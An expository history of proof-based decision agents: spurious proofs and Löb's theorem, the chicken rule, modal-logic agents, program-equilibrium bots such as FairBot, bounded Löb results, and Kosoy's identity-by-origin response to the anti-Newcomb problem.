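Anyone who reads the code of utility() would expect Q to fail. The code pays 10 for every action except 1, so the second half of X looks plainly wrong, and since Q has no proof limit, it would search forever. But X does have a proof:

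1. Suppose PA proves X. Then Q eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
2. The agent checks this proof, finds it valid, and returns the recommended action. So agent(Q()) = 1.
3. Therefore utility() = 5.
4. The first half of X is now true because utility() does return 5. The second half is true because its premise, agent(Q()) ≠ 1, is false.
5. So if PA proves X, then X is true. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what the programs do, so PA can prove this implication itself.
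6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
7. So Q finds a proof, the agent returns 1, and utility() returns 5.

One reader at first suspected that the proof system must be unsound, then saw that the second half of X is true if the agent returns 1. PA also proves, directly from the code of utility(), that agent(Q()) ≠ 1 implies utility() = 10. This implication and X can both be true only if agent(Q()) = 1, and the agent does return 1.

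The proof that Q finds is a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but "agent(Q()) ≠ 1 implies utility() ≤ 5" is true only because the agent returns 1, so it does not show what utility another action would give.

The same construction works for any action. If utility() returned n for each action n from 1 to 10, a version of Q could look for a proof that action 3 yields 3 and that no other action yields more, and the agent would return 3. The proof can't overstate what the chosen action yields, though. With the original payoffs, a proof that action 1 yields 50 would make the agent return 1 and receive 5, so PA would have proved something false. The agent gets exactly the utility stated in the theorem, as the 2010 agent does, and only the comparison with the other actions is misleading.

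Nesov commented that Q is dangerous because it ignores honest proofs and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. There is a very short honest proof that action 2 yields 10 and that no other action yields more, since utility() returns only 5 or 10. An ordinary search would accept this proof, but Q skips it and keeps looking, which Nesov called "motivated skepticism". Q's search still succeeds, because the agent's reliance on the result makes the theorem Q is searching for true.

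As written, Q needs exponential time. Slepnev had tried and failed to write a version that constructs its proof directly. A commenter sketched one that would join a proof of "if Q() is a valid proof of X, then X" to a proof that Q() is a valid proof of X, but didn't fill in the details.

### Why this doesn't happen to the 2010 agent

Suppose the 2010 agent faces the same payoffs, with agent() in place of agent(Q()). The statement "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 10" can be proved in a few lines, so the highest utility the search finds is at least 10. By the soundness argument, the agent gets that utility.

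Other theorems about action 2 couldn't change this. If the search also found "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 0", the agent would ignore it, because it already has a higher utility for the same action. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an algorithm that is also safe from misleadingly high values, because the agent would take the action with the highest proven utility and, since the proof is valid, receive that utility.

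The March 2012 agent receives a single theorem that already contains the comparison between actions, so it makes no comparison itself. Half of that comparison is an implication about actions the agent won't take. LessWrong's wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals*, last edited in 2022, defines these as spuriously *low* evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. A low evaluation keeps the agent from taking the action, so the premise that the agent takes it stays false and the evaluation stays true.

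Another kind of agent does its own searching, checking the shortest proofs first and stopping at the first theorem of this form. Orthonormal asked whether someone could write a utility() that makes this agent find a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know. Löb's theorem is hard to apply here because PA would have to prove "if X is provable, then X", and even if X has a proof, the agent may already have acted on a shorter proof of something else.

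In one of a commenter's several attempts, utility() itself searches for a proof that action 1 is best, and if it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else. He then noticed that this utility() would find the proof whatever the agent was, so action 1 really would be the better choice. In his last attempt, utility() searches for proofs in PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. Slepnev objected that one step treated two statements as incompatible, and gave a case in which both are true.

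### Spurious proofs by accident

Q is contrived, but Slepnev pointed out that a designer could write something like it by accident. Suppose utility() runs a long, complicated computation before returning 10. The proof that action 2 is best now has to deal with this computation. The spurious proof for action 1 doesn't, because its steps never reach that branch of the code. With made-up numbers, the proof for action 2 might grow from 300 symbols to 50,000 while the spurious one stays at about 5,000.

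A designer might reasonably have the program start its search with the actions likely to have shorter proofs. In this problem, it would first look for a proof that action 1 is best, as Q does, and would find the spurious one.

If the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the right choice, but the agent may still choose it because of a spurious proof. Its success would then be weak evidence of how well it does on other problems.

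The 2010 agent can also miss the honest proof if its search limit is too low, but raising the limit fixes this. A higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops at the spurious proof, because it stops before reaching the honest one.

### The chicken rule

By then, Slepnev and Nesov had already published a remedy, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011). It prevents the agent from proving too much about its own behavior. Before considering any utilities, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it immediately takes that action. The post calls this playing chicken with the universe, and the rule became known as the *chicken rule*. Nesov recalled that he had first stated it explicitly in April 2011, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

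The agent never has to follow this seemingly self-destructive rule if PA is sound. A proof of "agent() ≠ 2" would make the agent return 2, and the theorem would be false, so PA can't prove it. Nesov compared this to the standard proof that no program can predict whether every other program halts. Given such a predictor, one could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The agent would likewise contradict a prediction from its own proof system, so that system can't produce one.

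In the choice between 5 and 10, the rule works like this:

1. From the code of utility(), PA proves that action 1 pays 5 and that action 2 pays 10.
2. Suppose PA also proves "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 0". Since utility() can't return both 0 and 10, PA then proves "agent() ≠ 2".
3. By the chicken rule, the agent returns 2, so PA has proved a false statement.
4. If PA is sound, this can't happen. So 10 is the only utility that PA proves for action 2, and likewise 5 is the only one for action 1. The agent compares them and returns 2.

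The chicken rule would also stop Q. A proof of X, together with the code of utility(), would show that the agent doesn't return 2. An agent that applied the rule first would then return 2 without using Q's proof, making X false. If PA is sound, it therefore doesn't prove X, and Q finds no proof.

The rule's guarantee depends on the theory the agent uses. If PA proves a utility for every action, those utilities are unique and the agent takes the action with the highest one. The guarantee doesn't apply if PA can't prove what utility some action leads to.

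This version needs its provability oracle because the agent must establish that *no* proof of any length refutes one of its actions, which no ordinary program can do in general by searching. The oracle also makes the agent harder to analyse in PA, since proofs in PA can't in general retrace a run that depends on the oracle's answers.

In March 2012, Nesov proposed a limited version for agents without an oracle. The agent spends a fixed number of steps looking for refutations of its own actions and takes any action it refutes. This rule only has to protect the agent until it finds the honest theorems, but the designer has to know in advance how long their proofs are. A commenter added that the number of steps is part of the agent's code, so raising it might make those proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this was possible, though it doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the honest proofs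 don't depend on how the agent works.

### How the order of the search matters

An oracle alone doesn't prevent spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen showed this in 2014 with an agent that knows the order of its own search. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities, asking the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to each one. It stores the first utility for which the answer is yes. After checking every action, it takes the one with the highest stored utility.

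Suppose that it asks about 5 first for action 1, and about 0 first for action 2:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns 1. Then PA refutes action 2, so it also proves that action 2 leads to 0.
2. The agent's first question about action 2 is whether it leads to 0. The oracle answers yes, so the agent stores 0.
3. For action 1, it stores 5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 1.
5. So if PA proves that the agent returns 1, it does return 1, and PA can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent returns 1.

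The agent therefore gets 5, although it considered both actions and nobody supplied it with a biased proof. The argument depends on knowing the order in which the agent checks the outcomes, because a proof that action 2 leads to 0 matters only if the agent checks 0 before 10. If the argument were valid regardless of the order, PA could prove in the same way that the agent returns 2, and would be inconsistent.

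Benson-Tilsen then proved that only one kind of order guarantees the best action for this class of agents, whatever the true utilities are. For every action, the agent has to start with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any number. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA refuted an action, the oracle would confirm the highest utility for it, and the agent would take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take. The 2010 agent gets a similar protection from accepting any number as a utility, however large. (Later versions of the agent, written in modal logic, also do without a separate chicken rule.)

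Benson-Tilsen wasn't entirely happy with this result, since the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It's also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, and the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability 0, but in at least one framework this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal.

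### Adding a little randomness

Several readers suggested the simpler remedy of giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. No action would then be impossible, and the agent could compare expected payoffs instead of looking for implications. Slepnev replied that this fails when the world contains more than one copy of the agent.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose that the agent normally takes both boxes, and that the prediction and the choice each have a small, independent chance of being random. The agent then takes only the second box when its choice happens to be randomized that way. Even then, the prediction is almost certainly that it will take both, so the second box is almost certainly empty. Taking only that box looks worthless, and the agent keeps taking both. If the prediction and the choice share one source of randomness, they change together and the problem disappears.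 But a designer who arranges this has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which is something the agent was supposed to find out itself.

### The version in *Embedded Agency*

Many later readers know the example from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Here the agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and utility() returns the amount it takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

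agent() = 5 implies utility() = x, and agent() = 10 implies utility() = y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

With enough time, the agent always takes the $5, even though the procedure looks harmless. If the statement with x = 5 and y = 0 has a proof, the agent finds one and returns 5. The first half of the statement is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So the statement is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

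The agent differs from both the one Slepnev built in 2010 and the one in his March 2012 example. It does its own searching and has no Q to mislead it, but its code has the same bias as Q. The statement that gives the actual payoffs, x = 5 and y = 10, has a short proof, but the agent ignores it because only a proof with x greater than y affects its choice. If the agent looked for proofs that favour the $10 and took the $5 by default, the same reasoning would lead it to the $10.

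Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here, then describe an agent without this bias. It searches for proofs about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action according to the first proof it finds. This agent takes the $10 because the non-spurious proof is so short. But they argue that if someone replaced utility() with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof would be a spurious one that bypasses the complications.

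This repeats Slepnev's long computation, with nearly the same agent that orthonormal asked about in 2012. Demski and Garrabrant don't derive the result, and this agent may still act on some other proof before it reaches the spurious one. Their conclusion is plausible, but they establish it only for the biased agent.

They also doubt that uncertainty would help. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would probably do other senseless things too. The agent now has a well-defined expectation for both paths, but if this is why it goes left, its reasoning is flawed.

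Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally gives it experience of the results, but an action that nobody could have predicted may have different consequences from the same action done habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, but would never hire someone disposed to steal.

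People seem to choose between the bills easily. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this is harmless because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent's absurd prediction is about the better option, and further reasoning doesn't correct it.

### The 2015 assessment

Soares and Fallenstein considered whether proof search could serve as a general account of *counterpossibles*, or logically impossible suppositions. One of their examples is that if P turned out to equal NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This sounds right, and it seems it would still sound right after someone proved that P and NP differ. But in classical logic a false mathematical premise implies everything, so "the cryptography would be fine" would also follow.

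The algorithm uses an oracle to search through the possible outcomes, starting with the best. It takes as input a description of the environment and a description of the agent whose best action it should find. That agent can be the algorithm itself or another program.

When the algorithm evaluates itself, it does well even on a problem where an agent that considers only the effects of its actions does badly. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so an agent that considers only effects will pay. The researcher can predict this, and so releases the virus. The proof-searching algorithm first looks for an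 action that implies the best outcome, which is no blackmail and no loss. Refusing implies this outcome because the researcher would foresee the refusal, so the algorithm refuses.

Spurious proofs don't undermine this, because the algorithm acts on its own recommendation and starts with the best outcome. Acting on its own recommendation wouldn't be enough alone, since Benson-Tilsen's agent also acts on its own conclusions and can end up with 5.

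The decision program has no protection against misleading proofs when it evaluates another program. If the other program always returns Low, PA proves that it does not return Med. PA therefore also proves every statement of the form "if it returns Med, then X", so the decision program may recommend Med. Soares and Fallenstein called the proof-based approach "extremely powerful", but they found this failure troubling and doubted that logical implication was the right way to formalize impossible suppositions.

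How serious this failure is depends on the aim. Slepnev's account of "could" covered only an agent considering its own actions, so a program that always returns Low is not a counterexample to it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that could identify the best action available to any agent in any environment. Proof search gives wrong answers to that problem even in very simple cases.

They were less concerned that the algorithm needs an oracle, because they meant it to define the best action, not to be run. A bigger limitation is that some action must have a provable outcome. There may be no such proof if the environment involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the algorithm will do.

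The natural next step would be to use probabilities and calculate the expected utility given each action. But the probability of an outcome given an action is

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action),

and for an action that the agent is certain not to take, this is 0/0. So where proof search allows every answer about such an action, conditional probability gives none. To do better, one would need to know which laws of logic a deterministic program would break by returning something other than what it returns, and how this would affect the output of other programs. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that these questions had a meaning.

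## 2012 to 2016: the agent rewritten as a formula, and versions whose behaviour can be computed

An agent that nobody will run, like Soares and Fallenstein's, can be a formula of arithmetic instead of a program. The formula refers to provability directly, with no search and no proof limit. Nisan built such an agent in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) while working through *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and credited the ideas to Slepnev and Nesov.

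### An agent made of arithmetic

In Nisan's set-up, the world U() returns a pair of payoffs, one for each of two players. The agent A(U, i) has the value C or D. It receives the number that codes the world's formula, and an index i, 0 or 1, that selects the payoff to maximize. Four lines define its value:

1. If PA proves that A(U, i) = C, the value is D.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that A(U, i) = D, the value is C.
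3. Otherwise, if there are numbers a > b such that PA proves "A(U, i) = C implies that payoff i is a, and A(U, i) = D implies that payoff i is b", the value is C.
4. Otherwise, the value is D.

The first two lines are the chicken rule, and the third compares the actions. A appears in its own definition. A program would refer to itself by quining, but A is a formula, so the diagonal lemma is used to supply a formula that PA proves equivalent to its definition.

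Nisan's main result is about a world that pays player 0 one amount for C and a different amount for D. The agent's value is C exactly when C pays more. The proof assumes slightly more than the consistency of PA, namely that PA remains consistent after adding the axiom "PA is consistent". Suppose C pays 5 and D pays 10:

1. Line 1 never applies. If PA proved A = C, line 1 would make the value D. PA could verify this and would prove A = D too, so it would be inconsistent.
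2. Line 2 never applies either. If PA proved A = D, it could also prove that the value is C unless line 1 applies, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. So PA with the added axiom would prove both A = C and A = D.
3. As in the earlier choice between 5 and 10, a proof that C does better would let PA refute one of the actions, which steps 1 and 2 exclude. So line 3 doesn't apply, the value is D, and the payoff is 10.

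If C pays more, line 3 applies at once.

Nisan first described the function behind this agent as computable, but withdrew the claim when a commenter took the agent for a program that halts. If the agent did halt, PA could prove its output by following the steps of its run, but steps 1 and 2 show that PA proves neither A = C nor A = D. The formula defines a value for A but gives no method for finding it.

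The agent also cooperates with itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 if only one player defects. The players are A(U, 0) and A(U, 1), so they aren't two calls to the same program with the same input, and PA has to prove that they choose alike. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. After Slepnev suggested that it shouldn't be necessary, Nisan found a proof that divides the possibilities into three:

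- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, and line 1 gives both players D.
- If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, it also proves A = D for both players. Line 2 then gives both of them C.
- In all other cases line 3 decides. It can apply to player 0 only if PA proves that C leads to 1 and D leads to 0, which amounts to a proof that the players choose alike. Player 1 can use the same proof.

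PA can carry out this argument without determining which case holds. It therefore proves that the players choose alike, so line 3 applies to both and they cooperate. The argument does not require PA to prove its own consistency, but it relies on the symmetry of the payoffs. Nisan listed unequal payoffs among the open questions.

The agent needs a proof to choose C and otherwise chooses D, so the definition doesn't treat the two actions symmetrically. Because of this, Nisan could at first only conjecture that the agent would still do well with C and D swapped in the payoffs, and later proved it in the comments.

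### Boxes and fixed points

Nisan's proofs use little arithmetic beyond a few general facts about what PA can prove about its own proofs. Provability logic keeps those facts and leaves out the rest. Its formulas consist of letters that stand for statements, the usual connectives (¬ for "not", → for "implies", ↔ for "if and only if") and a box, where □X means "PA proves X". In 2014 Slepnev expressed the agent in this logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*.

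Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) collects the results that justify rewriting the agent as a modal formula. The standard system, GL (named after Gödel and Löb), proves a formula exactly when PA proves every statement obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading its boxes as "provable in PA". So if a problem can be stated in GL, reasoning in GL instead of PA loses nothing.

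Self-reference now comes from the fixed-point theorem, which applies to equations where each p on the right-hand side is inside a box. Some formula without p solves any such equation, and GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Without the boxes, an equation may have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or be solved by every statement, like p ↔ p. The solution of p ↔ □p is "true", which is Löb's theorem applied to Henkin's sentence. Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, whose solution is "PA is consistent".

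An agent's equation has the required form because the agent examines the world only through proofs. The world's equation doesn't need that form, since the world can run the agent.

The smallest example is in Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*. Someone asks, "Would you like some chocolate?" Let A mean that the agent answers yes, and U that it gets chocolate. The agent answers yes exactly if PA proves that yes leads to chocolate:

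A ↔ □(A → U).

If yes earns the chocolate, U ↔ A. The equation becomes A ↔ □(A → A), so A is true. If no earns it instead, U ↔ ¬A, and the equation reduces to A ↔ □¬A. Its solution is □(0 = 1), which is false if PA is consistent. So the agent answers no and again gets the chocolate.

### Newcomb's problem in boxes

Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) shows how to translate an agent with an oracle into a formula. Its example is a world that pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. Newcomb's problem has the same form, with 1,000,000 and 1,000 in place of 10 and 5:

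```
def agent():
    if provable("agent() == 1 implies utility() == 1000000"):
        return 1
    elif provable("agent() == 2 implies utility() == 1000000"):
        return 2
    return 2
```

Let a mean "agent() = 1", taking only the second box, and let u mean "utility() = 1000000". The translation then has three steps:

1. The code of utility() gives u ↔ a.
2. The code of agent() gives a ↔ □(a → u), because it returns 2 whenever the first test fails.
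3. Replacing u with a gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so a is true.

The agent takes only the second box. PA proves this, so it also proves the spurious but harmless statement that taking both boxes leads to 1,000,000. Slepnev first wrote that such spurious statements could not be proved. Fallenstein corrected this to say that either the agent gets the best outcome or it finds no spurious statements.

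Slepnev's slides work through a fuller version, in which the prediction has a letter of its own and the agent also considers outcomes that can't occur. Let p mean that the predictor expected the agent to take only the second box, t that the agent gets the thousand, and m that it gets the million:

p ↔ a,  t ↔ ¬a,  m ↔ p.

The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, trying "only the second box" first each time. The best outcome is to get both sums, but t and m can't both be true. So the first test, whether taking only the second box leads to both sums, comes to □¬a. The test for taking both boxes comes to □a. The third test is whether taking only the second box leads to the million alone, and it always succeeds. Altogether,

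a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□a,

where ∨ means "or". The agent takes only the second box if PA proves that it doesn't, or if PA fails to prove that it does. Because the unattainable $1,001,000 heads the list, the rule contains a chicken rule that nobody had to write in.

Agents that make observations need one letter for each possible observation. The slides give the example of an absent-minded driver. To get home, he must continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second, but he can't remember which one he has reached. At each he sees the result of a coin toss. The letter h means that he continues on heads, and s means that he continues on tails. He gets home after heads then tails if h ∧ ¬s (∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not"), after tails then heads if ¬h ∧ s, and never if the tosses match. The agent first looks for a policy that provably gets him home in all four cases, then in three,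 and so on. It settles on one that works in a single case, such as "continue on heads, exit on tails", and no policy does better. As in UDT1.1, it chooses the whole mapping from observations to actions at once.

### Why a computer can find the answer

The equation a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□a still has to be solved. One method is to go through a sequence of hypothetical cases, numbered from 0. In each case, □X counts as true if X is true in all earlier cases. Case 0 has no earlier cases, so every box is true there:

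| Case | □¬a | □a | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 and later | false | false | true |

Case 0 represents an inconsistent PA, and case 1 a consistent PA that proves its own inconsistency. These are the same special cases as in Nisan's proof. Once a provability box becomes false it stays false, so the truth value of a formula with finitely many boxes eventually stops changing. If PA is sound, the column settles on the formula's actual truth value. PA proves a formula only if it is true in every case. Here the agent does take only the second box, but PA can't prove this because it is false in case 1.

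Filling in such a table is mechanical, so a computer can find the action without searching through proofs. Fallenstein's primer warns that deciding in general whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the formula's length. This matters little for small decision problems, because their formulas are short.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had already used the method on programs that play against each other. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other, a result the group credits to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. Two members of the group wrote a program that computes what any two players of this kind will do.

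In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares extended that program, which is in the language Haskell, to a modal version of UDT. Their function takes three inputs:

- a number ℓ, which says how many consistency axioms to add to PA ("PA is consistent", then "PA with that axiom is consistent", and so on);
- the world, as formulas that give the outcome in terms of the action;
- a default action.

It builds the agent's formulas, and the evaluator then returns the action. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in order. It takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome being checked, or the default if there is none. In terms of the table, each added axiom removes the first remaining case from the list a proof has to cover.

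They tried the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. The program computed that the agent takes its default action, whichever that is. This contradicted their whiteboard proof, and when they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake.

With no added axioms, and with "only the second box" first in the list of actions, the table method shows that the agent takes only the second box in cases 0 and 3 and both boxes in cases 1 and 2. From case 4 on, every test fails and the agent takes its default action. Since the cases disagree, PA can't prove that the agent takes only the second box, so the predictor leaves that box empty. The agent gets 1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take only the second.

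### Critch's theorem for limited searches

These results don't apply directly to a program with a proof limit, because such a program can miss proofs that exist. Barasz and colleagues worked with unlimited proofs because arguments about limits are messy, and they expected their results to also hold for programs with suitable limits.

In 2016, Critch supplied the main tool, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It uses a form of PA with binary numerals and abbreviations, so writing a number k takes only about log k characters. The notation □ₙX means "X has a proof of at most n characters". Let E(n) be large enough that whenever □ₙX is true, PA can prove □ₙX in at most E(n) characters. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system.

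Now let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. The theorem is:

If PA proves "for all k, if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k)", then there is a threshold K such that PA proves "for all k > K, p(k)".

The proof follows Slepnev's argument of July 2010 but treats all values of k together, replacing his sentence B with a formula B(k). A single proof of fixed length covers B(k) for every large k. A proof in PA for a particular k needs only an extra line or two that mention k, which takes about log k characters. The limit grows faster than that, so the proof fits within it for every k beyond some threshold. This makes Slepnev's answer to Dai about proof lengths exact.

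Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of a FairBot with limit k cooperate with each other. Their code implies that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. The theorem then implies that they cooperate for every k above the threshold.

Critch extended this to pairs of different programs with different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever it can find a proof within its limit that the other cooperates, and that limit must increase with the length of the other's code. Above some threshold, all such pairs cooperate. Critch gave no figure for the threshold. Levine would obtain one for a particular proof system by first establishing the growth condition within that system, then using a repaired version of Critch's cooperation argument.

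### What this means for the August 2010 agent

Analysing Slepnev's agent() on Newcomb's problem doesn't require Critch's theorem, because the two action-utility theorems have short, direct proofs. Critch's theorem helps when a program acts *because* a certain proof exists, as the July programs do. It also applies to the biased agent in *Embedded Agency*, which takes the $5 once its search is long enough to reach the misleading proof.

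But agent()'s action also depends on there being no proof of a higher utility, and Critch's theorem can't rule out such a proof. So the theorem doesn't establish that two copies of agent() with unequal payoffs cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show how hard it can be to prove that a search fails. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If a proof that the search fails and the program defects fit within k symbols, the search would have found it. So proving that a search fails can take more symbols than the search allows.

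This leaves some simple pairings undecided. Suppose a FairBot with limit k meets a program that searches, with the same limit, for a proof that its opponent is a particular third program. The searching program defects if it finds a proof and cooperates otherwise. Its search fails against the FairBot, so it cooperates. But the FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, which requires proving that the opponent's search fails.

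Duclaux and colleagues show that if the FairBot found such a proof for large k, PA could prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length up to n. It is not known whether proofs that short exist, so the paper reports results for both cases.

They did settle a pairing that Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed as open in 2022. A FairBot with limit k plays against a mirror-image program, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The solution uses no estimates of proof length:

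1. Exchange "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, in the programs and in the proofs. Since the proof system treats the two words alike, every proof becomes another valid proof of the same length.
2. The exchange turns each program into the other, so the two always make opposite moves.
3. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.
4. So the FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, whatever the limit.

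Duclaux and colleagues checked these results, including the bounded Löb theorem, in the proof assistant Lean. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI models. An earlier formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covers nine programs and all 45 possible pairings, including each program with itself. A third, in Lean, covers the players that Barasz and colleagues studied, without limits on proof length. All three formalizations cover programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, not a program that compares action-utility theorems.

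### The three forms compared

Slepnev's slides call programs with a provability oracle equivalent to arithmetic formulas, and programs with a fixed proof limit "almost" equivalent. The difference appears when an agent has to prove that some search fails. PrudentBot, designed by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect against such a program because its search for a proof fails. PA can't prove that the search fails, so PrudentBot checks the second condition in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program with a proof limit needs a larger limit instead, because moving to a stronger theory doesn't solve the problem. So it is reasonable to expect every result to carry over if a designer can choose the limit for each search separately,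 but this leaves open what happens when all the programs have the same limit.

| | Program with a proof limit | Formula of arithmetic | Modal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of self-reference | Quining (the recursion theorem) | The diagonal lemma | The fixed-point theorem |
| Computability | Always halts, but the search takes exponential time | Has a definite value, but no general method finds it | A computer can work out the action from the formulas for the agent and the world |
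| What can be proved | The agent gets the utility it acts on, if PA is sound; programs that act on finding a proof cooperate above some threshold | The agent makes the right choice in simple problems and cooperates with itself when payoffs are symmetric, given a consistency assumption | The exact action in any problem that boxes can express, and how it changes with added consistency axioms |

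## 2015 to 2026: whether source code is the right way for an agent to identify itself

The agent works from a complete description of itself, whether it is a program, an arithmetic formula or a modal formula. That description also determines what the agent counts as itself, which is anything that provably gives the same output, wherever it is and however it arose. One forum member imagined a universe that is a Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If evolution inside the grid produced a pattern equivalent to the agent's code, the agent would have to treat that pattern's output as its own.

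Vanessa Kosoy, posting as Squark, argued in *Identity and quining in UDT* (March 2015) that source code gives an agent too little information about who it is, and that its origin should count too. A programmer who builds an AI knows where it is, for example inside a particular robot. Kosoy saw no reason to let the AI mistake itself for something else that happens to have the same source code.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

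Kosoy's example changes one detail of Newcomb's problem. The predictor doesn't simulate the player. It simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. With udt() as a fixed copy of the UDT agent, the program looks like this:

```
def utility():
    first = 1000
    second = 0 if udt() == 2 else 1000000
    return second + (first if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

If the player is the UDT agent, agent() and udt() are the same program. The problem is then the ordinary Newcomb problem, and the player takes only the second box and gets 1,000,000. If the player is instead the program "return 2", udt() is unchanged, so the second box is still full and the player gets 1,001,000. Any agent that considers only the physical effects of its choice also gets 1,001,000.

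The text of utility() is the same as in Nesov's variant, except that udt() replaces agent2(). In Nesov's variant, the second program is meant to predict the player, so a designer who changes the player has to change the predictor too. In Kosoy's problem, the predictor stays the same when the player changes. Someone who sees only the text of utility() can't tell the two problems apart. Kosoy concluded that a UDT agent that knew it was about to face this problem would rewrite itself as something else if it could, which is a bad sign for a theory of rational choice.

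She later added a note that the problem wasn't new. drnickbone (2012), in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, had posed it for Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, along with a harsher one. In the harsher problem, a predictor simulates the agent choosing one of ten boxes and puts $1 million in the box the agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. The agent being simulated can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Anyone else can work this out, take box 1 and win for certain.

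One objection to the 2012 problems was that the players have different information, because every agent except the simulated kind knows it isn't in the simulation. A follow-up variant removes this difference by having the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a timeless agent or a two-boxer. The timeless agent takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000 half the time, an average of $500,000. The two-boxer averages $501,000 because it always gets the extra $1,000. A commenter replied that the two-boxer is still making a mistake. If it took only the second box, that box would also be full in the half of cases where the predictor simulates it, so it would gain $500,000 on average and give up $1,000. It comes out ahead only because the timeless agent doesn't make the same mistake.

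### Identity by origin

Kosoy called the program or person that builds the agent its precursor, or P. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, a UDT agent evaluates how good things would be if its own code computed f, while Kosoy's agent evaluates how good they would be if P had built a program that computes f. If P had built a two-boxer, udt() would still have returned 1, so her agent takes both boxes in the anti-Newcomb problem. In the ordinary Newcomb problem the predictor examines whatever P built, so her agent takes only the second box.

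The simplest form of this rule has a flaw. Suppose the predictor simulates an agent that follows Kosoy's rule, and the player follows it too. If the player suspects that P built an agent of this kind, then supposing that P's agent takes only the second box tells it something about the simulation as well. The two choices are linked again, and the player may take only the second box. Kosoy therefore tried several other suppositions about what P built:

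| What the agent supposes P built | Quining? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any program that computes f | No | The link to the simulation can return |
| A lookup table for f | No | With many possible inputs, the table is astronomically large |
| A particular program that starts after a fixed delay | No | The agent ignores its input during the delay |
| Some program that begins by giving output o on the input received | No | The agent doesn't compare whole mappings, so it fails problems that require this |
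| The agent's own code, with a first line that gives output o on the input received | Yes | The agent needs its own code |

The lookup table breaks the link because it doesn't reason about anything. The third row includes a delay because the best program might be the rule itself, and without the delay the agent would then evaluate itself evaluating itself without end.

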